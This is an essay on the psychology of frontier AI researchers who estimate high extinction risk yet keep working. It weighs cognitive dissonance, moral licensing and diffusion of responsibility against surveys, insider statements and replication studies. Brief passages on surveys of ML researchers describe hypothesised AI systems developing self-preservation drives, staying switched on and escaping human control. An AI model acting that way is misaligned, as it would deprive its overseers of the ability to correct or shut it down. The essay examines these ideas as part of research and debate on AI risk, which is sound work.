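# Cognitive dissonance and diffusion of responsibility among researchers building risky AI

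## AI researchers who think their work could kill everyone

Some people building the most capable artificial intelligence say publicly that it could kill all or nearly all humans, and they keep building it. Social psychologists have long studied how people live with conflicts between their beliefs and their actions, and how people feel less responsible for an act when many others take part in it. Whether those findings explain AI researchers' behavior depends first on what the researchers believe.

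In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with the goals its makers intend, and is not clearly on track to find one.

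Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, followed with a thread in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Marks, they continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win the race, though many staff badly want to slow down. Marks does safety research in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely.

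Other insiders have given figures as high or higher. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, though the cited statement has no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown comes first.

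These numbers are hard to compare. One covers a decade, and another covers three years under a stated condition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Strictly, an extinction-risk estimate is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will kill all or nearly all humans, while the slang term "p(doom)" can include several kinds of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, so readers should not make much of the difference between 10% and 15%. Even so, a researcher who cannot honestly put the risk below several percent still has to decide whether to keep doing the work.

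Many outsiders doubt that the researchers mean it. Critics call the warnings hype, meant to raise company valuations or to invite regulation that would favor the largest firms, and Hubinger's post came weeks before an expected stock market listing. If the critics are right, there is no conflict between belief and conduct for psychology to explain. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* argues that the researchers are sincere because people in this circle were publishing the same fears by 2008, when they had no AI company's share price to defend. This testimony is more useful because Goedecke does not share their confidence in the argument. Hubinger's post also suggests sincerity, since a safety lead's admission that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would be an odd way to promote it. This evidence does not prove that any one person is sincere, but it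 seems unlikely that all of them are insincere.

### Who works at a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It employs researchers, as well as lawyers, salespeople and the engineers who keep the computers running. The most important distinction among the researchers here is between capabilities research, which is meant to make AI models more able, and safety research, which is meant to make them less dangerous. Coxon did capabilities research, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Hubinger and Marks work on safety.

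The line between safety research and building stronger models depends on the purpose of the work, so it blurs in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents, but it also improves the product. A safety researcher can say, as Marks does, that the job exists to lower the risk, while someone who trains the next, stronger model needs a longer argument to justify the work. Both are paid by the same company, though, and a respected safety team may make it easier for a lab to recruit and to reassure governments.

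### What surveys of the field have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) is the largest survey to ask AI researchers for extinction-risk estimates. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. They were 15% of those contacted, and they were paid to take part.

All participants got a general question about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%. Each participant then got one of three more direct questions. For the main version, 1,321 people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind. The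 median was again 5%, while the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also records. This gap implies that a minority gave very large numbers. For another version, 661 people estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control advanced AI. Across the three versions, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%.

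"Disempowerment" would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the answers are not pure extinction-risk estimates.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing a survey this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it varies its framings, reports how much they matter, and compared the demographics of respondents with those of people who did not respond. Dietterich's objection does make the exact figure less reliable. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on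 how the researchers put the question. And only about a tenth of their own respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The 5% is therefore a rough opinion, mostly from people who had not studied the question closely. Even so, a large share of the field, when asked, did not treat the danger as negligible.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In the study of a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the main question before the discussion began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on AI extinction, so they don't represent any wider group.

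In a newer and larger survey, by contrast, few respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024 at a response rate of 7.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think these hide the diversity of opinion among researchers. Instead, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers. Malicious use came first, at 11%, while about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. They present this as a corrective to public talk of extinction.

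The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The same researcher can assign a 5% chance to extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

Support among researchers for slowing AI development may also have grown. In 2023, 35% of the respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked about pace said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the gap at most suggests a shift, and a preference about pace is not an estimate of extinction risk.

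Surveys of the whole field do not measure the views of frontier lab staff in particular. Of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest included government employees and people at all kinds of firms. The survey by Grace and colleagues sampled published authors, but much of the work at frontier labs never appears in a journal. It also found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. This finding does not refute Marks, who was describing AI developers rather than the whole field, but it leaves insiders' testimony as the only evidence for the claim about senior staff.

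More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The letter is the closest thing to a head count of lab employees who think their work could kill everyone, but a signature only shows support for a policy, and people with quite different estimates of the risk could have signed.

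### High estimates, low estimates and no estimate

AI researchers include at least three groups: those who rate the risk high, those who have considered the arguments and rate it low, and those who have never properly encountered the arguments. People often treat them in public debate as a single group that either believes in the danger or does not.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of several technical terms. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are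 overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Many respondents did not know the terms used in the debate. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with such terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

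Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the literature, and less from rejecting the premises. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried look for the literature. And when Field had participants read a short passage, which for some was a well-known argument for concern, their views hardly changed. Still, the survey shows that low concern in a poll can come from not knowing the case for concern as well as from having weighed it and found it poor.

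Researchers who think the risk is close to zero, or who have never thought about it, have no obvious conflict to resolve. But a low estimate could itself be a result of the job. A researcher who once worried may have since persuaded themselves that the risk is lower, and surveying each person only once would not reveal that change.

Researchers outside the labs also fail to act on alarming beliefs. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task soon enough "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

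### The puzzle, and five possible answers

The puzzle concerns people who rate the risk high but freely continue work that, by their own account, may contribute to it. Leaving can be expensive. Anthropic employees wait six months for their stock to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Coxon left after four. But the prospect of losing money tempts people to stay rather than forcing them to.

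A crude calculation shows why the conduct seems to need explaining. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If one researcher's work accounted for a millionth of that risk, the researcher's share would be 800 deaths. This assumes that the work adds to the risk. Researchers who believe that their work lowers the risk, or that someone else would do it if they didn't, will reject the figure, and may be right to.

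Psychology offers four explanations for why these researchers continue their work. The first is self-justification. People feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their own conduct, and researchers who keep the job may adjust their beliefs until the job seems right. The second is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to do something questionable because they have done, or plan to do, something good. Safety work could make it easier for researchers to accept taking part in the AI race. The third is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because many people share in an act, and training a frontier model takes many people. The fourth is compartmentalization, which keeps knowledge of the danger apart from daily work, either in one person's mind or through an organization's rules on who may know what.

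A competing explanation is that these researchers have thought it through and choose to continue because they expect someone to build the technology anyway and think the world will be safer if they are among the builders.

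## Self-justification: how cognitive dissonance could keep researchers at work

People who find it hard to change what they do often change what they think about it instead. The psychologist Leon Festinger developed this idea in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). If Festinger was right, a researcher who joins a frontier lab with serious fears about AI could lose those fears over a few years without learning anything reassuring about the technology.

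### Festinger's theory

Festinger used "cognition" for anything people know or believe, including about their own conduct. Two cognitions are dissonant if one of them, taken alone, implies the opposite of the other. For most people, "I help to train frontier models" and "frontier models may kill everyone" would be dissonant. Festinger thought dissonance is uncomfortable and drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat.

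The strength of the feeling depends on how much each cognition matters to the person. Festinger treated it as a proportion:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

Dissonance is D / (D + C), where D is the combined weight of the beliefs that conflict with a person's conduct and C is the combined weight of the beliefs that support it. Suppose a researcher gives "my work may kill everyone" a weight of 9, and gives all the reasons for staying (interesting problems, good pay) a combined weight of 3. Dissonance is then 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75. If the researcher finds new reasons for staying with a combined weight of 6, dissonance falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. Reducing the weight of the alarming belief from 9 to 3 instead would also lower it to 0.5, since 3 / (3 + 3) is 0.5.

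Quitting would reduce the dissonance further. Once the researcher has left, the danger supports the decision and the attractions of the old job count against it, so the ratio becomes 3 / (3 + 9), or 0.25. But the formula leaves out what the researcher would lose by quitting. Festinger thought people tend to change whichever cognition is least resistant to change. Conduct is hard to change when a salary, friendships and perhaps a visa depend on it. An extinction-risk estimate is very easy to change, because it is a judgment about an event without precedent, and no measurement will prove a researcher wrong for moving from 15% to 3%. A chemist who wanted to feel better about a toxic product would at least have to explain away the test results. This is the strongest reason to expect AI researchers' beliefs to shift to fit their jobs.

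The weights in the example are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure real ones. They represent importance, not probability, so a researcher can keep giving an estimate of 10% for years and still feel less and less dissonance if the figure comes to mind less often.

Festinger and later psychologists described several kinds of dissonance reduction. At a frontier lab they might look like this:

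| Way out | What a researcher might do | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Resign, or take a job outside AI | The danger now supports the person's conduct |
| Lower the estimate | Decide that the risk is 1% and not 10% | D shrinks |
| Add reasons | Come to believe that AI will cure diseases, or that a less careful company would otherwise win | C grows |
| Make the conflict seem trivial | Keep the 10% figure but joke about it, or rarely think about it | D shrinks, though the stated estimate stays the same |
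| Deny responsibility | Decide that executives, the market or a government settle what gets built | The danger no longer conflicts with the researcher's own conduct |

Each of these could also come from honest reflection. Someone who hears that a colleague's estimate has fallen cannot tell from that alone whether the colleague found a good argument for the lower estimate or just wanted a reason to lower it.

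### The classic experiments

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known test of the theory in 1959, in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Male students at Stanford spent an hour on tedious jobs, such as filling and emptying a tray of spools and turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered one group $1 and another $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

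The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1, with 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20, worth more than $200 today, was reason enough to tell a small lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 brought their lie closer to the truth by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, points out that reinforcement theory, a leading approach at the time, would have predicted the reverse, with the larger reward producing the larger change of mind.

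Under dissonance theory, a very large salary should reduce a researcher's need to justify the work, because the money is already a strong reason to stay. A researcher who admits to being there for the money can explain the job without lowering their estimate of extinction risk. The pressure should be greater on someone who joined out of idealism and would be ashamed to give money as the reason, because that person needs the work itself to be right. This fits poorly with the usual remark that high salaries lead AI researchers to adopt comfortable beliefs. If better-paid researchers turned out to be more complacent than worse-paid ones doing the same work, the finding would favor the rival theory over dissonance theory.

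A second line of experiments concerns effort. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, also from 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about the psychology of sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read much milder words, and the rest joined without a test. All of them then heard the same recording of the group, a dull conversation about the sexual behavior of lower animals. The women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion 97.6 points on average, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none. According to an Atlantic article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, people who had invested little in joining could more easily see how boring the group was.

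Getting into a frontier lab usually takes years of study and a competitive hiring process, and the work then demands long hours. On this account, the effort would itself make the work seem more valuable. One weakness of the comparison is that Aronson and Mills assigned women to the severe test at random, whereas people choose to spend ten years on machine learning, often because they already think it worthwhile.

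### Whether lab work should produce dissonance

Later psychologists found that inconsistency did not always change people's minds, and they tried to explain when it would. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio gave the most influential answer in *A New Look at Dissonance Theory* (1984). They argued that people feel dissonance when they hold themselves responsible for causing something unwanted. People must have acted freely and been able to foresee the result. They must also attribute the bad feeling to what they did rather than to, say, a stuffy room.

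An experiment by George Goethals, Cooper and Anahita Naficy (1979) shows what foreseeability means here. Students who opposed doubling the size of their university's incoming class recorded speeches in favor of it. They later learned that the recordings would go to the admissions board. Those who had known this beforehand changed their opinions, and so did those who had heard only that other groups might get the recordings. Those who had received no hint did not change their opinions.

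Free choice is the easiest of the conditions to find at a frontier lab. Staff have the skills to work elsewhere, and some do resign. A researcher who believes that the technology will arrive whatever any one person does can still choose where to work.

Anyone who joins a lab today can also foresee the harm, because many insiders have published estimates of it. But students in these experiments believe that a committee will soon read their arguments, whereas an AI catastrophe may be years away and may never come. It is unclear whether a 10% chance of an enormous harm disturbs people as much as the near certainty of a small one. A researcher can also plan to leave before the work becomes too dangerous, while a student who has already handed in an essay has no such option.

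Felt responsibility is the most doubtful condition for dissonance, because one engineer among thousands may feel very little. If so, Cooper and Fazio's account implies that no dissonance arises and the engineer has nothing to justify. Self-justification and diffusion of responsibility are therefore partly rival explanations for why the same person stays calm, though people often list them together.

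### Hinton and Bengio on themselves

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In a New York Times interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he expressed regret about his life's work and said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

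Hinton's remark is close to a textbook case of adding a reason or denying responsibility, and he himself called the argument an excuse. The remark is weaker evidence about why people stay, because he made it after leaving, about work already done, and people who still depend on an argument seldom call it an excuse. He also called the excuse normal, which suggests that the argument was common in the field. The argument could also be true, since other people were working on neural networks.

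Hinton gave a further reason in the same interview, which bears on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023), Hinton had thought the danger was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Someone who believes this has little cause for dissonance when doing ordinary research on neural networks.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, wrote about a similar change of mind in August 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he first corrected a BBC headline that claimed he felt "lost" over his life's work, then described the psychological difficulty behind it. He writes that for most of his career he hardly thought about the dual-use nature of science (the same results can serve good or harmful ends), because his work was academic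 and the results seemed so far from human abilities. He now considers this "wrong and short-sighted", and admits he also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this. Bengio told TIME that it is "very challenging psychologically" to realize that work meant to benefit humanity may be catastrophic, and compared the realization to learning that one has been building a bomb. According to TIME, the adjustment took all winter and much of the spring.

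Bengio describes having looked away from the danger. He may have done so because it was uncomfortable to think about, but also because the systems of the time could barely label a photograph, and his account is consistent with both. Dissonance theory fits less well with what happened next. Hinton and Bengio had put decades of effort and their reputations into neural networks, so by the logic of the initiation experiment they should have been among the last to call the field dangerous. Instead, both became more alarmed when the systems improved. These are only two cases, however, and scientists who felt the same discomfort but talked themselves out of it would have had no change of mind to tell reporters about.

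### The 2024 replication

Festinger and Carlsmith's study was an early example of induced compliance, in which an experimenter gets people to argue for something they reject and then checks whether their opinion has changed. In the standard later version, students write an essay against their own views. Those who are told they can refuse are expected to change their minds more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

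*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) is the largest test of this so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was modeled on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had only ten students per group and found an implausibly large effect. Most students in the replication read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group was told to write arguments in favor. A second group was given the same task but was reminded that taking part was "completely up to you", and signed a form to confirm it. A third group was equally free to refuse but wrote about other policies the university might consider.

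Students who heard the reminder felt freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who had not heard it. But the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Support for the fee rise afterwards averaged 2.60 in the group with a free choice and 2.66 in the group without one, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations. Writing the arguments did raise support, as the third group, which had not argued for higher fees, averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the free-choice group.

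So people moved toward what they had written, whether or not they felt free to refuse. This could still be dissonance in Festinger's original sense, which requires only inconsistency. The students who wrote against their own views reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that the discomfort caused the change. In the free-choice group, the students who felt most conflicted ended up the least favorable to the fee rise. The change could also be self-persuasion. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something may find a few of them convincing, even if they have no discomfort to relieve.

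Self-persuasion would also matter at a frontier lab, where staff write blog posts, recruit colleagues and explain to their families why the work is worth doing. If producing arguments is enough to shift opinion, these routine activities could change their beliefs even if they never felt a conflict.

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory against the replication in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a Psychology Today column republished by QOSHE. They argue that the experiment never created a true low-choice group. A rating of 4.4 is near the middle of the scale, so even those students felt fairly free, and the theory predicts that they would change their minds too. Two other teams reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their minds more. The Harmon-Joneses also question the choice to repeat a 1983 article in which only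 one of two experiments had worked, and they point to thousands of studies that used other methods.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, agree that their result does not disprove the theory, but reply that psychologists had counted nine earlier studies as support for it although those studies reported even higher feelings of choice in the low-choice group. The link between feeling free and changing one's mind is only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while arguing for them and be harder to persuade.

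Their survey of the older literature is more damaging. Sleegers and colleagues found 103 earlier experiments that used this essay method and varied choice. The experiments averaged about 17 people per group, and none had the roughly 86 per group needed to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The evidence for two of the ways to reduce dissonance in the table above is similarly weak. The studies they list from the 1995 article on trivialization had 10 to 12 people per group, and those from the 2006 article on denial of responsibility had 13 to 16. Thousands of supportive experiments are less reassuring if most were this small, because small studies are easier to publish when their results are striking.

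The Harmon-Joneses had also suggested that a short unrelated task at the start of the session could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people are almost always busy with something, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever appear outside a laboratory. By that reasoning, it would hardly ever appear among researchers at AI companies, who have plenty of unrelated tasks.

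### The group that expected a flood

The famous founding story of Festinger's theory concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would destroy much of North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her followers under false pretenses. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after no flood came, members who had avoided publicity began eagerly seeking converts. Writers still cite the book for the idea that committed people respond to contrary evidence by believing more strongly. Applied to AI, this idea would suggest that warning signs make researchers more devoted to their projects.

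Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers and concluded that its central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Members had sought recruits for months before the predicted date: they sent letters to editors, announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings and tried hard to recruit visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

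The notes also describe how far the observers interfered. Riecken had let members treat him as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked a leading member, Charles Laughead, for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything for the cause: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Only then did Martin write the message that the group's goodness had prevented the flood. Laughead's reply is a vivid example of someone believing because of what he has given up, but he was speaking to a supposed fellow believer who had just asked him for reassurance.

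Some think this does little harm to the theory. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, calls Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow and says that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy and its reinterpretation. The Harmon-Joneses reply that the theory never predicted that belief would always strengthen or would stay stronger forever, and that the evidence for it now comes from experiments. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity.

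The defenders are right that a theory can survive a bad case study, but this case was the main support for the claim that whole groups hold their beliefs more firmly when the facts turn against them. Kelly also lists later studies of other failed prophecies in which groups lost conviction or members. That leaves little reason to expect an AI lab to become more committed in the face of contrary evidence.

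### Estimates that stay high

The best-supported result is that people who argue for something they dislike feel some discomfort while doing it and come to dislike it a little less. In the 2024 study, the shift was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the students still firmly opposed higher fees afterwards. The effect might be much larger for a researcher who spends years at a lab than for a student who writes for five minutes, but no one can work out how much larger from a study of students.

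The more serious problem with self-justification as an explanation of AI researchers' behavior is that many insiders' risk estimates remain high. If people at frontier labs relieved dissonance mainly by lowering their estimates, few of them would announce a 10% or 50% chance of extinction. Samuel Marks's remark that the most senior staff are the most concerned also counts against this explanation, since they have presumably invested the most.

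A defender of the theory can answer that these people reduced their dissonance in another way, by adding reasons for staying. This may well be true, but it illustrates a complaint by Sleegers and colleagues that the theory allows so many ways to reduce dissonance that almost any outcome fits. A lowered estimate would count in its favor, and so would an unchanged estimate accompanied by a new argument. A fair test would record people's estimates and reasons before they joined a lab, ask again some years later, and compare them with similar people who had turned down the same job. Experiments on self-serving judgment, which assign people to a side at random, come closest to this.

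Dissonance is not needed to explain low estimates either. David Krueger, an AI researcher, gives a simpler explanation in the New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction*. By 2012, after several waves of hype had led to disappointment, most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded and had turned to narrow tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant. Krueger thinks the main reasons are cultural and historical, and that many researchers do not know the arguments. A researcher can pick up this attitude from a supervisor without ever having had a worry to suppress.

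### Yudkowsky and Soares on why builders carry on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, gives several reasons why intelligent people would build it, and treats none as a sufficient explanation.

They accept part of the cynical answer, that each person gains money and status while hardly affecting the outcome. They quote Elon Musk, who warned about AI for years before starting an AI company, as concluding that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". But they think other causes matter more. One is that the field has grown used to extreme risk. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times that. Anesthesiologists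 had also grown used to too much danger. Their patients' death rate stayed roughly level for more than two decades because it looked low beside the risks of surgery, then fell about a hundredfold after the profession adopted simple monitoring standards.

They also blame selection and the optimism common among founders in every industry. In their view, people who fully grasped the danger did not start AI companies, and those who did had found a way to believe that it would turn out well. Selection would fill a company with people whose beliefs suit their work, just as self-justification would, even if nobody's beliefs had changed after they were hired.

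One of their observations does resemble dissonance reduction. AI researchers often say that they must build the technology before China does, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began in 2015. They suspect that it sounds like a reason that could justify the work, whether or not it is anyone's real motive. The timing is suggestive but proves little, because Chinese companies threatened American labs much less then than they do now, and people can find good reasons for their work after they have started it.

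Yudkowsky and Soares's most distinctive suggestion is that many builders do not quite believe what they say. Such people can follow the argument that AI will cause human extinction and repeat its conclusion without expecting extinction the way they expect traffic when crossing a road. As evidence, the pair point to missing emotion, for instance in an AI founder's remark that the technology would probably end the world but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime. They present this explanation as a guess. They campaign against these companies, though they knew many of the founders before the companies existed. Calm speech is also poor evidence of what someone feels, since surgeons and soldiers talk calmly about death too.

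If researchers say that AI is dangerous but don't feel it, dissonance is a weaker explanation for why they stay. The belief would have little weight in Festinger's formula, however high a probability they give it, and would cause little discomfort. They could work for years without needing to justify staying. Dissonance would arise only if somebody first made the danger vivid and personal. Psychologists do roughly this in hypocrisy experiments, when they remind people of their own failures to act on what they preach.

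## Moral licensing: safety work and good intentions as permission

Research on moral licensing suggests that people who have just acted on a principle may feel freer to neglect it, whereas hypocrisy experiments assume that people want their conduct to match their principles. Someone who gave blood in the morning might feel entitled to dodge a train fare in the evening. At a frontier lab, the good deed could be doing safety research or choosing to work for the company that seems most careful. A researcher could then help train a more dangerous model without first feeling bad about it, and without lowering their estimate of extinction risk.

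### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways a good deed could have this effect. One is that good deeds earn moral credits, like deposits in a bank account, which people can spend on something they know to be wrong. The other is that good deeds provide moral credentials, which make a later act look innocent. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, give the example of a manager who has just objected to racist statements. The manager can then prefer a white applicant to an equally qualified Black one and still feel unprejudiced.

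If licensing works through moral credits, a researcher at a lab might admit that a launch is reckless but feel that a year of safety work has earned some leeway, which should eventually run out. If it works through moral credentials, the researcher would not see the launch as reckless, because careful people are in charge of it, and could go on feeling this way for years. Experiments have not settled which account is right.

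Benoît Monin and Dale Miller introduced the idea of moral credentials in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In one experiment, participants who were first given the chance to reject openly sexist statements were more willing than others to favor a man for a stereotypically male job. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes another of their experiments, in which people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for the next.

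Other psychologists found the same pattern with other good deeds. In a 2010 study, people who had the chance to buy environmentally friendly products then shared less money with a stranger and stole more from the experimenters. Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant's *Prospective Moral Licensing* (2015) tested deeds that people had only planned, and reported that people gave more racially biased answers when they expected to do something good later. Donnelly and colleagues also list a 2014 experiment in which people cheated more when they expected to give to charity. Planned good deeds matter here because much of the good that AI researchers hope to do also lies in the future.

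### Why the effect shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between the group averages. At that size, the average person who has done a good deed later behaves worse than about 62% of the comparison group. An experiment needs roughly 160 people per group to have a good chance of detecting such an effect, but these studies averaged about 80 people in total.

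Small studies can mislead because journals prefer significant results. With 20 people per group, a result is statistically significant only if d is about 0.64 or more, whereas 0.2 is enough with 200 per group. If the true effect is zero, a few small studies will still pass the threshold by luck, and all of these will report a large effect. If journals publish only these, the published average will be large too, however many studies go into it. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

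Kuper and Bott tried to correct for this bias in the data from a later meta-analysis, but first they had to fix mistakes in it. The earlier team had entered one result from the green-shopping study twice, at d = 3.2 and d = 3.5. The real figure was about 0.5, but the original paper had labeled standard errors as standard deviations, which inflated the effect. After these fixes, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27 before any correction for bias.

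Their first correction compares each study's effect with its standard error (SE), which is larger in smaller studies. A straight line through the results gives:

d = −0.05 + 1.36 × SE

A study with 22 people per group has a standard error of about 0.3, so the line predicts an effect of 0.36. With 200 per group, the standard error is about 0.1 and the predicted effect is 0.09. A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, and the line predicts an effect of −0.05 for it, which means no licensing. The second correction estimates how much less likely a nonsignificant study is to be in the data than a significant one, and adjusts the average to compensate. It gave an effect of 0.18, which fell to about 0.05 or lower when Kuper and Bott assumed that researchers and journals also favored results that just missed significance.

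Kuper and Bott do not conclude that the effect is zero, because the first method can overcorrect. Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both methods. A group of laboratories tested 3,134 participants in a replication of Monin and Miller's work and found an effect of 0.15, which is within that range.

Other replications found less evidence of licensing. Blanken and others had already tried three times to repeat a study in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* reports no licensing in any of them, the largest of which had 940 participants. Donnelly and colleagues then picked studies at random from the literature and repeated them with two and a half times as many people. Of the 25 findings they examined, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing,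 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite effect.

### Whether anyone is watching

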